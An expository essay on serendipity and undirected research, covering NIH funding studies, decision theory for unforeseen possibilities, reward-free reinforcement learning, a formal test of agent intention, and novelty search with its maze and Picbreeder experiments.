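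The question has mattered most in arguments about research funding. In 1945 Bush argued against tying science to particular social goals, because medical progress so often came from unexpected places. Senator Harley Kilgore wanted public science aimed at social and economic needs. The argument has continued ever since at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest single funder of biomedical research. Campaigners ask for more money for particular diseases, and NIH directors reply that research on one disease often helps with another. Sampat and Yaqub call this "a hypothesis, not a fact", and set out to test it.

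A review on the legal website Jotwell summarises Bhaven Sampat's first results. Between 50 and 60 per cent of the publications from NIH grants fell outside the grant's main disease area, and nearly half the drugs he studied could be linked to a grant in a different area from their own. Among drugs based on patents that NIH researchers held, about 30 per cent traced back to basic grants with no disease focus. Of those that traced back to a disease-focused grant, about three-quarters were first used for the disease the grant targeted and 23 per cent for a different one.

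*Unexpectedness in medical research* (Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues, 2024), a later and much larger study, covered 90,962 grants that began between 2008 and 2016. The NIH labels each grant with the diseases and research areas it concerns, but not the resulting papers. Aslan and colleagues therefore trained a program on the grants' abstracts and labels, and used it to label the papers. They then compared about 1.25 million pairs of a grant and a resulting paper, and counted a label as unexpected if the paper had it and the grant didn't.

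In 70 per cent of the pairs, the paper had at least one unexpected label. Some labels are nearly synonyms, such as "tobacco" and "tobacco smoke and health", and when the researchers grouped similar labels, the figure fell to 58 per cent. They estimated that allowing for false labels would lower these figures to 66 and 55 per cent. They also had experts classify 38 pairs by hand. The experts found an unexpected disease in 18 of the 19 pairs where the program had found one, and in 4 of the 19 where it hadn't.

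The 70 per cent figure supports Bush less than it appears to, because a single new label is enough to put a paper in that group. A paper on diabetes and kidney disease that came from a diabetes grant counts as unexpected, even though the diabetes campaigners got what they asked for. Only 13 per cent of the papers shared no label with their grant, or 11 per cent after grouping. Aslan and colleagues say their results give some support to both sides.

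They also compared more and less targeted grants. Papers from disease-oriented grants had a slightly smaller share of unexpected labels, as Bush would have predicted, but this difference nearly vanished among the main kind of grant that scientists propose themselves. When the NIH set money aside for a narrowly defined topic and asked for applications, the resulting papers were more likely to have an unexpected label, by about three to five percentage points depending on the model. Perhaps such calls attract scientists from other fields who bring their old interests with them. The difference is small and the study doesn't establish its cause, but it doesn't support the view that telling scientists what to work on keeps them from straying into other topics.

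The study tracks departures from a grant's abstract, but Aslan and colleagues point out that a topic missing from the abstract may not have surprised the researchers. An applicant may have planned the kidney study all along and written the abstract for a committee that cared about diabetes. We know what Bell expected because she said so, but nobody has asked the investigators behind the 1.25 million pairs what they expected.

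### Freedom, time and permission to fail

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) is the best-known evidence that scientists do better with more freedom. It studied investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity that funds people instead of projects. The institute supports them for several years at a time, lets them change direction and is forgiving if the first years go badly. NIH grants of the time had shorter review cycles and more clearly defined deliverables, and a scientist whose project failed could easily lose her funding.

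Because Howard Hughes investigators are already outstanding scientists when the institute appoints them, Azoulay and colleagues compared them with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They weighted this group to resemble the investigators before their appointments, then compared how each group's output changed. They estimated that the appointment raised an investigator's output of papers by 39 per cent, and of papers in the most-cited one per cent by 96 per cent. The investigators also produced more flops, papers with fewer citations than anything they had written before. The keywords on their papers suggested that they were moving into new topics.

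We would expect people who take bigger risks to produce both more hits and more flops. But Howard Hughes investigators had more time, security, money and prestige as well as looser aims, so we can't conclude that the looser aims were responsible. If the chemist has five years instead of one, she will get through more of the compounds on her shelf, using the same test. If her employer also promises not to sack her when a shelf yields nothing, she may try more unusual compounds. But only a looser aim would let her spend a month on a compound that makes the bacteria glow without killing them. Hits also aren't necessarily unsought discoveries, because a highly cited paper may report exactly what its author was looking for.

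Some later studies have varied one of these things at a time. Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, had people run a lemonade stand on a computer. Some earned a share of the profits throughout, while others earned a share only of the profits from the second half, so early failures didn't reduce their pay. Those paid only for the second half explored more and were more likely to find the best strategy. Everyone had the same definite aim of making money selling lemonade, so tolerance of failure can encourage exploration without loosening aims, at least in this task.

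Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, asked American academics how they would respond to hypothetical grants of different sizes and lengths. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but the effect was small, and untenured professors didn't respond the same way. This is weak evidence, since people may not do what they say in a survey, but it suggests that extra time is worth less to someone who may lose her job.

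Extra time should still make accidents more likely. Copeland cites the philosopher Rachel McKinnon, who argues that people can't make themselves luckier but can learn to keep going longer, which gives them more chances to be lucky. This would help a scientist with a fixed target as much as one without. None of these studies ran a fair test of looser aims, which would give similar scientists the same money, time and security, and let only half of them change what they were looking for.

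### What the famous accidents can prove

Defenders of untargeted research often argue from history that governments shouldn't tell scientists what to look for, because so many great discoveries, such as penicillin and X-rays, were accidents. Computer scientists have a separate argument against setting objectives, based on the behaviour of search algorithms.

To find out whether looser aims produce more unsought discoveries, we need to compare how often targeted and untargeted projects lead to them, and stories about individual discoveries don't provide that comparison. Suppose a country pays for 900 targeted projects and 100 untargeted ones. The targeted projects lead to 18 great discoveries that nobody was looking for, and the untargeted ones to 2. Both kinds of project produced accidental discoveries at the same rate, 2 per cent, and nearly all of them came from targeted projects. Yet people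 who read a history of the twenty accidents might well conclude that planning is hopeless. If the untargeted projects had led to 10 accidental discoveries instead of 2, there would be a case for funding more of them. A historian could write an equally engaging book in either case, and we don't know the real numbers.

The stories also fit the argument badly, because Buchner had a target when he made his extract and Goodyear had thought about little besides his for ten years. Yaqub argues that Goodyear's kind of accident is compatible with targeting, since the target was right and only the route was unexpected. He also argues that if accidents are just as common in targeted research as elsewhere, the case for basic research gets weaker. Serendipity alone therefore doesn't weaken the case for targeted research.

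One reply is that frequency is the wrong measure, since a few accidents may matter more than all the others together. Yaqub takes this reply seriously and describes a chain of at least eight accidents that begins with a fever cure from the bark of a Peruvian tree. William Perkin was trying to make quinine, the bark's active ingredient, when he accidentally made a dye. Dyes later gave Paul Ehrlich the idea that a chemical might attach to bacteria and kill them, and the chain ends with the mass production of penicillin. Even very rare chains like this would strongly support Bush's side if most of them started in untargeted research, but Perkin's research had a target.

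Accidental discoveries are a clearer argument for public funding of research than for untargeted funding. A company that pays for research may get a result that a rival can use but it can't, so it will spend less on research than would be good for everyone. Yaqub points out that unexpected results widen the gap between private and public benefit. A government can make up the shortfall in spending with either targeted or untargeted grants.

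A funder can also choose a target and still let researchers leave it. Yaqub takes Buchner's kind of discovery as a reason to give agencies with a mission a broad remit. He also warns that researchers may feel so bound to a target by their patrons and future reviewers that they refuse to be distracted from it. A grant for work on bacterial proteins would have done Buchner no harm if he could spend some of it on yeast without asking permission. Having to ask would have done harm, because he would have had to tell a committee in advance how valuable studying the froth would be.

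## Valuing and intending results that cannot be listed in advance

A committee that wants to know how valuable an experiment will be is asking for something like its expected utility. To work this out, someone lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the value of each by its probability, and adds up the products:

EU = Σ p(outcome) × u(outcome)

If the chemist thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that her shelf holds a compound worth £5 million, and that the tests are otherwise worthless, then testing the shelf is worth £50,000 on average. The biologist can't do this calculation because she can't list her possible results in advance. She could write down "something interesting" and make up a probability and value for it, but then the committee would be judging her made-up numbers.

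Economists and computer scientists have developed methods that need less information than this. Some let her leave her future wants unspecified, and others let her add possibilities later.

### Keeping options open

Someone packing for a trip may take both a raincoat and a sun hat because she doesn't know which she will want. *On Flexibility of Future Preference* (1962), by the economist Tjalling Koopmans, was an early attempt to put this kind of choice into economic theory. In the conference volume *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Koopmans describes it as an attempt to express formally "a present preference for flexibility in future preferences".

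Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considers a person who chooses between menus now and will pick a single item from her menu later. If she knew her future taste, a menu would be worth exactly as much as its best item. Kreps allows her to prefer a menu of two items to either item alone, and shows that, under certain conditions, she chooses as if she were uncertain about her future tastes. One can write the value of a menu M as

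V(M) = Σ p(s) × max u(x, s)

where s stands for a possible future taste, p(s) for its probability, and max u(x, s) for the value of the item in M that she would like best if she had that taste.

Suppose she has two equally likely tastes. Item a is worth 10 to her under the first and 0 under the second, and item b is the reverse. Then:

- V({a}) = ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5
- V({b}) = ½ × 0 + ½ × 10 = 5
- V({a, b}) = ½ × 10 + ½ × 10 = 10

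She should therefore be willing to give up anything less than 5 to put off the choice until she knows her taste. The biologist has a similar reason to freeze some of her extract. She may want to spin it or stain it next week, and a frozen tube lets her do either.

The economist reconstructs the tastes in the formula, and the person choosing need not have thought about them. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, points out that the usual versions of the theory can't separate a person's tastes from her beliefs. In the example, suppose instead that the first taste has a probability of ¼ and makes a worth 20, while the second has a probability of ¾ and makes b worth 6⅔. All three menus keep the same values, so nobody could tell from her choices of menu which set of numbers was right. Sadowski addresses this by looking at how her choices of menu vary with objective states.

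Her later choices are also evidence of what she failed to foresee. If she once thought that adding b to a menu containing a made no difference, but now sometimes chooses b, she had probably overlooked a taste she could develop.

This is about as close as the theory gets to describing a discovery. She can be wrong about what she will want, but every item has to be on the menu from the start. The biologist can list "spin it" and "stain it", but not what either would show her, which is what would make one worth more than the other. If a menu contains an item she can't describe, she can't assign it a value under any taste, so she can't say whether it would be the best item.

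Herbert Simon suggested planning without a final goal. In the later editions of *The Sciences of the Artificial*, he compares planning to painting in oils, where each patch of colour gives the painter new ideas about what to do next. In his view, what people call their final goals are really standards for choosing the starting conditions they leave to whoever acts after them. He favoured leaving those people plenty of alternatives and avoiding commitments they couldn't undo.

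Simon's advice fits Kreps's formula if we add the immediate value of an action to the value of the menu it leaves. Suppose the biologist can use all her extract today, which gives a result worth 6 but leaves only option a. If she uses half instead, the result is worth 3 and she keeps both a and b. The first plan is worth 6 + 5 = 11 and the second 3 + 10 = 13, so she should save half.

Taken too far, this would be advice never to commit to anything. Zamecnik's group seemed to give up options when it turned down yeast and spent years on rat liver, but the commitment also gave it new ones, because by the end it could do experiments on protein synthesis that few others could. A planner who counts only the options a commitment closes will undervalue it, just as she would undervalue the partial plans that Bratman describes. The options it opens are harder to count, since nobody in 1948 could have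 listed "find out what the radioactive leucine is attached to" as an option.

### Possibilities nobody had thought of

Suppose the biologist has three explanations for her cloudy extract. She gives a probability of 0.6 to clumps of protein, 0.3 to dirt in the tube and 0.1 to bacteria. She is uncertain which is right. Then a technician asks whether it might be fat from the cells. Until then she was unaware of that possibility, so she had no opinion about it, not even that it was unlikely.

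Bayes' rule covers the case in which she rules an explanation out. If clean tubes go just as cloudy, she crosses out dirt and scales up the other two until they add up to 1, which gives about 0.86 for protein and 0.14 for bacteria. Protein is still six times as likely as bacteria. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a similar rule for the opposite case, in which the list gets longer. They call it reverse Bayesianism. As *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) states it, for any events E and F that she already had in mind,

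new p(E) / new p(F) = old p(E) / old p(F)

If the biologist gives fat a probability of 0.2, the other three explanations have to share the remaining 0.8 in their old proportions:

| Explanation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Protein | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Dirt | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Bacteria | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Fat | – | 0.20 |

Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, derive rules of this sort from conditions on a person's choices. One condition, which seems reasonable, is that her ranking of lotteries doesn't depend on which actions she is considering. If she prefers a guaranteed £40 to an even chance of £100, hearing about fat shouldn't change her preference.

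But the 0.2 is the biologist's own guess. She could have given fat 0.02 or 0.9 and still kept the old proportions. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025), which applies the rule to dealings between two parties, adds an assumption called "wariness" to ensure that at least some of the new possibilities get some probability, but it doesn't fix how much. The paper also raises the concern that in strategic settings, one party may have a motive for drawing the other's attention to a possibility. For example, if the technician's brother sells fat filters, the biologist may want to take that into account.

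It isn't obvious that the old proportions should always survive, either. Suppose the technician had instead pointed out that washing-up liquid can leave glass with a film that turns cloudy when warm. The biologist had only been thinking of dust, so she might now reasonably think the tube is more likely to be at fault, relative to protein, than she did before. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue against treating the rule as a general requirement of rationality, partly because it can be unclear which of a person's beliefs are old and which are new. In *Dynamic Awareness*, Halpern and Piermont (2020) propose a model in which becoming aware of something can change the relative likelihoods of things the agent already had in mind.

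A defender of the rule can say that the technician both made the biologist aware of a possibility and gave her evidence about washing-up liquid. *Unforeseen Evidence* has a more general rule that allows for both steps and reduces to reverse Bayesianism when there is nothing to learn in the second. This helps in many cases but perhaps not in this one, because the biologist may have known all along which liquid the laboratory used and what it does to glass, and never have thought of it in connection with her tubes.

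How she should revise her probabilities depends on what she meant by "dirt". If she meant dust, the film is a new possibility, and under reverse Bayesianism she takes some probability away from protein to make room for it. If she meant anything on the glass that shouldn't be there, "dirt" already included the film, so she only has to divide her 0.3, perhaps into 0.2 for film and 0.1 for dust, and protein stays at 0.6. The philosopher Chloé de Canson favours this second picture in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, where she defends ordinary Bayesianism and holds that growing awareness consists in getting better at telling possibilities apart. The biologist probably never settled which she meant, so either answer would be defensible.

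A discovery can also make an old possibility impossible. Karni, with Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020), extended the original theory to allow for this.

So far the biologist has been reacting to surprises, but to decide whether to spend a month on her extract, she would have to allow for them beforehand. Steele and Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021) describes the puzzle this creates. People can't control what they are unaware of, and any growth in their awareness surprises them, yet they seem to learn which situations are likely to surprise them in this way. An explorer landing on an unmapped island should expect to see things she has no name for, while a chess player doesn't expect to meet a new piece.

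An entomologist can sometimes even estimate the chance that the next beetle she catches will belong to a species new to her sample. The statistician I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953, which he credited to Alan Turing. It divides the number of species seen exactly once by the number of animals caught. If she has caught 200 beetles, and 14 species have turned up only once, the chance is roughly 7 per cent. She doesn't need to know anything about the species she hasn't found. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) studies a similar kind of sampling and gives a condition under which finding a new kind of object leaves the relative likelihoods of the old kinds unchanged.

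The biologist can't use Good's method directly, because her results don't come sorted into species. She would have to decide whether today's froth is the same kind as yesterday's. The method also gives only the chance of finding something new, not its value.

Karni and Vierø (2014) deal with the second problem directly. In their theory, a person has beliefs about how likely she is to discover unknown consequences, and also assigns a utility to consequences that she can't imagine and that may not exist. Suppose a month of routine work is worth 4 to the biologist. A month on the extract has a 90 per cent chance of producing something familiar, worth 2, and a 10 per cent chance of producing something she can't now describe. If the value of that is u*, the month is worth

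0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × u* = 1.8 + 0.1u*

This is more than 4 only if u* is more than 22, so if she chooses the extract, we can infer that she values the unknown result at more than 22. But we inferred that number from her choice, so it can't give her a reason for the choice. Nor could she use the theory to check whether 22 was too high. The unknown result might be a cure or a poison, and u* has to account for both possibilities.

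### Exploring before the reward is known

One way around this problem is to prepare for whatever turns out to be valuable. Computer scientists have studied this idea in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Normally the agent receives rewards from the start. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, divide the work into two phases. In the first, the agent explores its environment without any reward and records what happens. In the second, it receives a reward function and must work out a good policy (a rule for choosing actions) from its records alone.

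Imagine a robot with a week to wander around a hospital at night. After that, the staff will tell it whether to deliver linen, patrol the corridors or do something else, and it will have to make its plan without exploring again.

The environment in the theory has S states, such as the rooms, and A actions, such as the ways to move. Each episode lasts H steps, and each step can earn a reward between 0 and 1. Jin and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their algorithm's records are good enough to produce a policy whose expected total reward is within ε of the best possible. The guarantee holds for any number of reward functions, even if someone picks each one after seeing how the agent did on the last. Ignoring logarithms and some smaller terms, the number of episodes is at most of the order of

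H⁵S²A / ε²

They also show that no algorithm can do much better, since any algorithm needs on the order of H²S²A / ε² episodes. An agent that knows its reward from the start needs only about H²SA / ε², so not knowing the reward multiplies the number of episodes by roughly S. If the hospital doubles from 20 rooms to 40, the number of episodes needed roughly doubles for a robot that knows its job and quadruples for one that doesn't.

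The algorithm explores by setting temporary goals. For each state and each step, it assigns a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step, and uses an existing learning method to find policies that get there. On arrival, it acts at random. It then runs these policies repeatedly, picking among them at random, and uses the records to estimate how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. With these estimates, it can plan for any reward using ordinary methods.

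The algorithm can neglect states that are nearly impossible to reach. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, even the best policy reaches a certain state only once in a million episodes. Since no step can earn more than 1 point, missing that state lowers the agent's total reward by at most H millionths of a point on average. Neglecting such states makes sense for a hospital robot, but less sense for a laboratory, where a one-in-a-million accident might be worth more than everything else put together. The theory excludes such cases by limiting the reward for each step.

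The guarantee also assumes a finite, known set of states and actions. The reward can be anything, as long as it is for being in one of those states or taking one of those actions. If the biologist's robot records her tubes only as "clear" or "cloudy", nobody can later ask it for more froth, because it didn't keep that information. Jin and colleagues' agent is much like Kreps's chooser, who has every item in front of her and doesn't know which she will want. The agent doesn't need probabilities for its future tastes, because it prepares for all of them.

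Later work reduced the number of episodes this kind of exploration needs. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) improves on Jin and colleagues' bound with an algorithm that explores to directly reduce its uncertainty about the value of every policy under every reward. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) treats environments too large for a table of states. The agent describes each situation by d numerical features, and the number of episodes depends on d rather than on S. Judging by its title, *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) claims that in these linear environments, exploring without a reward requires no more episodes than learning with one. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022) makes a similar claim about adding safety constraints to the exploration phase.

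Features are easier to supply than a complete list of states, but somebody still has to choose them. An agent whose features include temperature and colour can prepare for any reward that depends on them in the right way. If the reward depends on smell instead, more exploring with the same features won't help.

### What an explorer of new things intends

Suppose an agent explores because it values anything new, and it finds something green. Did it intend to find something green, or only something new? To answer this, we need a definition of intention precise enough to apply to a machine. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) offer one in *The Reasons that Agents Act*.

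By their initial test, an agent intended an outcome of its action if another action would have been just as good for it, had that action been guaranteed to produce the same outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he wouldn't bother with the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He didn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

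The full definition allows for several outcomes and for chance. Ward and colleagues use "setting" for a complete specification of the things outside the agent's control. Let π be the agent's policy and π′ an alternative it could have followed. The agent intentionally causes an outcome in a setting if that outcome belongs to a collection of outcomes and settings for which

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′ with those outcomes guaranteed in those settings

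and nothing in the collection is superfluous. Take a spy who wants to send enemy submarines into a minefield, and who signals east or west depending on where the mines are. He intends the submarines to go east in the settings where the mines are in the east, and west in the others.

Now consider a robot chemist that can either heat an extract or repeat yesterday's run. It compares the result with its records and gets a utility of 1 if the result is new and 0 if it isn't. So far it has recorded only clear extracts. Its model of the world contains three equally likely settings:

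| Setting | If it heats the extract | If it repeats the run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Green | Clear |
| 2 | Blue | Clear |
| 3 | Clear | Clear |

Heating has an expected utility of ⅔ and repeating has 0, so the robot heats the extract.

To test whether the robot intends newness, we guarantee that repeating the run would also produce something new in settings 1 and 2. Repeating is then worth ⅔, the same as heating, so the robot no longer has a reason to prefer heating. If we guaranteed newness in only one of the two settings, repeating would be worth only ⅓ and the robot would still prefer heating. The robot therefore intends a new result in each of the two settings.

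To find out whether the robot intends the particular colours, we instead guarantee that repeating the run would turn the extract green in setting 1 and blue in setting 2. Neither colour is in the records, so repeating is again worth ⅔, and both settings are again needed. By this definition, the robot intends green in setting 1 and blue in setting 2, and it also intends that the result be new. Oddly, it doesn't intend the two as a pair, because guaranteeing the colour makes it superfluous to guarantee newness.

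The calculation distinguishes the explorer from a robot that wants only green, even though it may seem wrong to say that the explorer intended green when blue would have done just as well. For a robot that gets a utility of 1 only for green, heating is worth ⅓, and guaranteeing green in setting 1 is enough to make repeating just as good. For the explorer, that guarantee makes up only half of the difference between the two actions, so its reason for heating the extract is partly green and partly the possibility of blue.

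Ward and colleagues' definition handles this case more sensibly than the earlier definition it builds on, by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner. Under the earlier definition, an agent intends to bring about an outcome only if no other possible outcome would be better for it. Suppose the explorer gets 2 for blue and 1 for green, because blue is less like anything in its records. The earlier definition then implies that it intends blue but not green, although the chance of green is part of why it heats the extract. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, it still intends both, each in its own setting.

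A bigger difference between the robot and the spy is that the spy knows where the mines are when he sends his signal, while the robot heats the extract without knowing which setting it is in. The definition doesn't require it to know. A person in its position would probably say, "I meant to get something new, and it happened to be green." On Bratman's view of the video game, someone can do a thing intentionally while intending only something else, so we could say that this person produced the green extract intentionally without intending green. Ward and colleagues use the two expressions interchangeably, so their definition can't capture this difference.

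All of this assumes that green was in the robot's model. The definition applies to the agent's own model of the world, in which each variable has a finite list of possible values. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause only what it believes its decision can affect. In one of their examples, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis didn't intend to kill his uncle by running over the pedestrian, because in his model they were two different people.

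If the robot's list of results contains only "clear" and "something else", then in settings 1 and 2 it intends only "something else". An observer who has seen the green extract can draw up a new model that lists green, but the robot didn't act on that model. So an explorer intends both the particular result and its newness if it could have listed the result, and otherwise intends only that the result be new. For example, if the biologist sets out to find something new and finds a pale layer that nobody had ever described, she intended to find something new but didn't intend to find the layer.

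Ward and colleagues also have a version of the test for observers who can't see inside the agent. The observer changes the environment so that an outcome is guaranteed, then checks whether the agent's behaviour changes. Other researchers had trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it kept running to the right, so on this test it hadn't intended to get the coin. Ward and colleagues warn that the test assumes that the system adapts to such changes roughly as a rational agent would, and that it is unclear how far language models do.

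An observer could test whether the robot chemist heats things in order to find something new by guaranteeing it the utility for newness whatever it does, and seeing whether it stops heating them. To test whether it intended green, she would first have to think of green. She would also need to know how the robot compares a result with its records. If it measures only how much light passes through the tube, it may not distinguish a pale green extract from a clear one, and then it won't count the green one as new.

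## Algorithms that search for novelty instead of a target

Novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley first described in 2008, is the best-known algorithm that searches without a target. It rewards a candidate solution for behaving differently from earlier ones, regardless of how close it comes to solving the problem. In some tests it has solved problems that an algorithm rewarding closeness to the goal almost never solved.

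### Why an objective can mislead

Lehman and Stanley work in evolutionary computation, where programs search by roughly imitating natural selection. A program scores a population of candidates with a fitness function, picks the best as parents, and copies them with random changes (mutations) to make the next generation. The fitness function usually measures how close a candidate comes to the objective.

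Scoring attempts by how close they come to the objective works badly if the way there first leads away from it. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens around a person's fingers when she pulls them apart. To get free, she first has to push them further in. A program that scored her attempts by how far apart her fingers were would discard the one attempt that helps. The slave boy in the *Meno* had the same trouble when he tried a side of three feet, which gave almost the right area but brought him no closer to the diagonal.

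Lehman and Stanley use the term "stepping stones" for the intermediate steps that help a search reach its objective. They argue that the stepping stones to an ambitious objective often score badly, so a search that keeps only high scorers tends to discard them. A designer who knows the stepping stones can reward each one in turn, but she usually doesn't know them when the objective is ambitious. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* concludes that the more ambitious the objective, the less its fitness function helps guide the search.

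The strength of this claim depends on the definition of a deceptive problem. Lehman and Stanley count a problem as deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm won't reach the objective in a reasonable time, which makes nearly every hard problem deceptive, whatever makes it hard. *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search* gives a more useful definition, in which a problem is deceptive if the search must take harmful steps before it can reach the best solution. Some ambitious problems don't require such steps. Adding up a million figures by hand is a huge job, but every figure added brings the end closer. In the early 1990s, researchers were already arguing about how much deception matters. Some thought its importance was exaggerated, and one concluded that only problems with some deception are challenging.

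### How novelty search works

Before the search starts, the designer chooses a set of measurements for comparing what candidates do. A candidate's measurements give its position in a behaviour space. The program then repeats four steps:

1. It runs each new candidate and records its position in the behaviour space.
2. It scores the candidate by its average distance from its k nearest neighbours, which can come from the current population or from an archive of earlier candidates.
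3. If the score is above a threshold, it adds the candidate to the archive.
4. It picks the highest scorers as parents and mutates them to make new candidates.

In symbols, the score of a candidate x is

ρ(x) = (1/k) × Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

where μᵢ is its i-th nearest neighbour and i runs from 1 to k.

Suppose the only measurement is how many metres a robot travels. The archive holds robots that travelled 0, 1, 2 and 8 metres, and k is 2. Leaving out the rest of the population to keep the sums short:

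- A robot that travels 3 metres is 1 away from its nearest neighbour and 2 away from the next, so it scores (1 + 2) / 2 = 1.5.
- A robot that travels 6 metres is 2 away from its nearest neighbour and 4 away from the next, so it scores (2 + 4) / 2 = 3.

The program is more likely to select the robot at 6 as a parent. If the threshold is 2, that robot also goes into the archive and the other one doesn't. A robot that travels 7 metres would have scored 3 before this, but now it has neighbours at 6 and 8 and scores only 1. The program can't directly create a robot that travels 5 metres to fill the gap, and can only alter the parents' controllers and test the results.

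Lehman and Stanley argue that the number of new behaviours a search can find is limited, because many different controllers produce the same behaviour and physics restricts how many behaviours are possible. A two-legged robot is rewarded for falling over in a new way, but the new ways of falling soon run out, and then only a robot that stays up for a while can do anything new. They also used a method called NEAT, which starts with small neural networks and gradually adds parts to them, so simple behaviours tend to appear before complicated ones.

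Novelty search still needs the objective for checking whether a candidate has solved the problem and the search can stop. The chemist could choose each compound because it was unlike any she had tried, and still stop when one killed the bacterium. So a person can use novelty search even if she knows exactly what would count as success, as long as she ignores that knowledge when choosing where to look next.

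### Mazes and walking robots

In Lehman and Stanley's main test, a simulated robot had to find its way through each of two mazes in a fixed time. One version of the program rewarded robots for ending up near the goal. Another rewarded them for ending up where earlier robots hadn't, and a control version picked parents at random. Dead ends close to the goal made distance a misleading measure of progress, especially in the harder maze. Each version was run 40 times on each maze.

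| What the program rewarded | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nearness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Nothing (random parents) | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed 18,274 evaluations on average, compared with 56,334 for the version that rewarded nearness to the goal. In the hard maze, rewarding nearness was no better than picking parents at random.

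They also evolved controllers for a two-legged robot that had 15 simulated seconds to walk as far as it could. Over 50 runs, robots evolved with novelty search travelled 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for those evolved by rewarding distance. The best robots from the two methods travelled 13.7 and 6.8 metres, respectively. A robot can at first score well for distance by falling a long way forward, and more than 40 per cent of the runs that rewarded distance settled on gaits of fewer than four steps.

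Lehman and Stanley chose the hard maze because it was deceptive, so it shows how badly an objective can fail, not how often. The walking task is better evidence because other researchers had already used it as a test, usually with some help built in, such as symmetrical legs. Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is "better". Once it finds a solution, it does not favour improving it, so they suggest switching to an ordinary objective then. They also report that Jean-Baptiste Mouret repeated the maze result with a different evolutionary method. In his tests, novelty alone was quickest, but novelty combined with nearness to the goal gave more exact solutions.

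### The aim behind the measurements

Lehman and Stanley described each maze robot by where it finished because they cared about the place it reached, not its route. If they had counted left turns instead, the search would have collected robots that spun on the spot in new ways. The designer's choice of measurements therefore still reflects her aim, because it determines what kind of difference the search looks for without specifying the result.

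Novelty search still solved the hard maze when the floor was divided into a four-by-four grid and every finish in the same square was treated as identical, but it took about three times as long. When robots were described only by their distance from the goal, it solved the maze in 11 of 40 runs. Two robots can be equally far from the goal in different parts of the maze. If one that finished in a dead end was already in the archive, the program gave the other a low novelty score even if it had found a useful corridor.

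*Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones* (2017) warns that in a large behaviour space, novelty search can spend most of its effort in regions that never lead to anything promising. But recording more measurements of behaviour doesn't necessarily cause this problem. When Lehman and Stanley recorded each robot's position 200 times in a run, giving 400 numbers, novelty search did about as well as before. In a separate test, they recorded only where each robot finished but removed two walls of the maze, and novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs. Robots could now reach new finishing places by wandering in slightly different directions outside the maze, which didn't help the search find a way through it. Rewarding robots for finishing near the goal did no better, succeeding in 2 of 100 runs.

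The biologist's laboratory is more like the maze without its outer walls, because she could get a new result every day by warming her extract a tenth of a degree more than the day before. Lehman and Stanley suggest rewarding novelty only in candidates that meet a minimum requirement, just as living things have to reproduce whatever else they do. In the maze, the requirement could be that robots finish inside it. The biologist could require a change big enough to see without instruments, but she would then miss any small change that mattered.

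### Breeding pictures

Picbreeder was a website where people bred pictures. Stanley reports in *The Picbreeder Experiment* that over 1,000 users bred almost 10,000 pictures in seven years. A user looked at 15 pictures and picked the ones she liked, and the site showed her their mutated offspring. She could publish the result for other users to breed from. A small network drew each picture by calculating the brightness or colour of every point from its position.

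Most pictures that such networks can draw are meaningless blobs, but users found a car, a butterfly, an apple and, most famously, a skull. The skull's ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and users had picked them for their own appeal. In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) tried to breed such pictures on purpose, using six of them as targets for Picbreeder's own software. A fitness function replaced the user and chose the parents by comparing pictures with the target. Each target had 20 runs, with 150 pictures per generation and up to 30,000 generations per run.

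| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Runs that matched it | Average generations in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 of 20 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 of 20 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 of 20 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 of 20 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 of 20 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 of 20 | – |

Woolley and Stanley argue that the program would have done even worse with a stricter way of comparing pictures. The early ancestors of the Eye look nothing like an eye, so a program that measured resemblance more accurately would have discarded them sooner.

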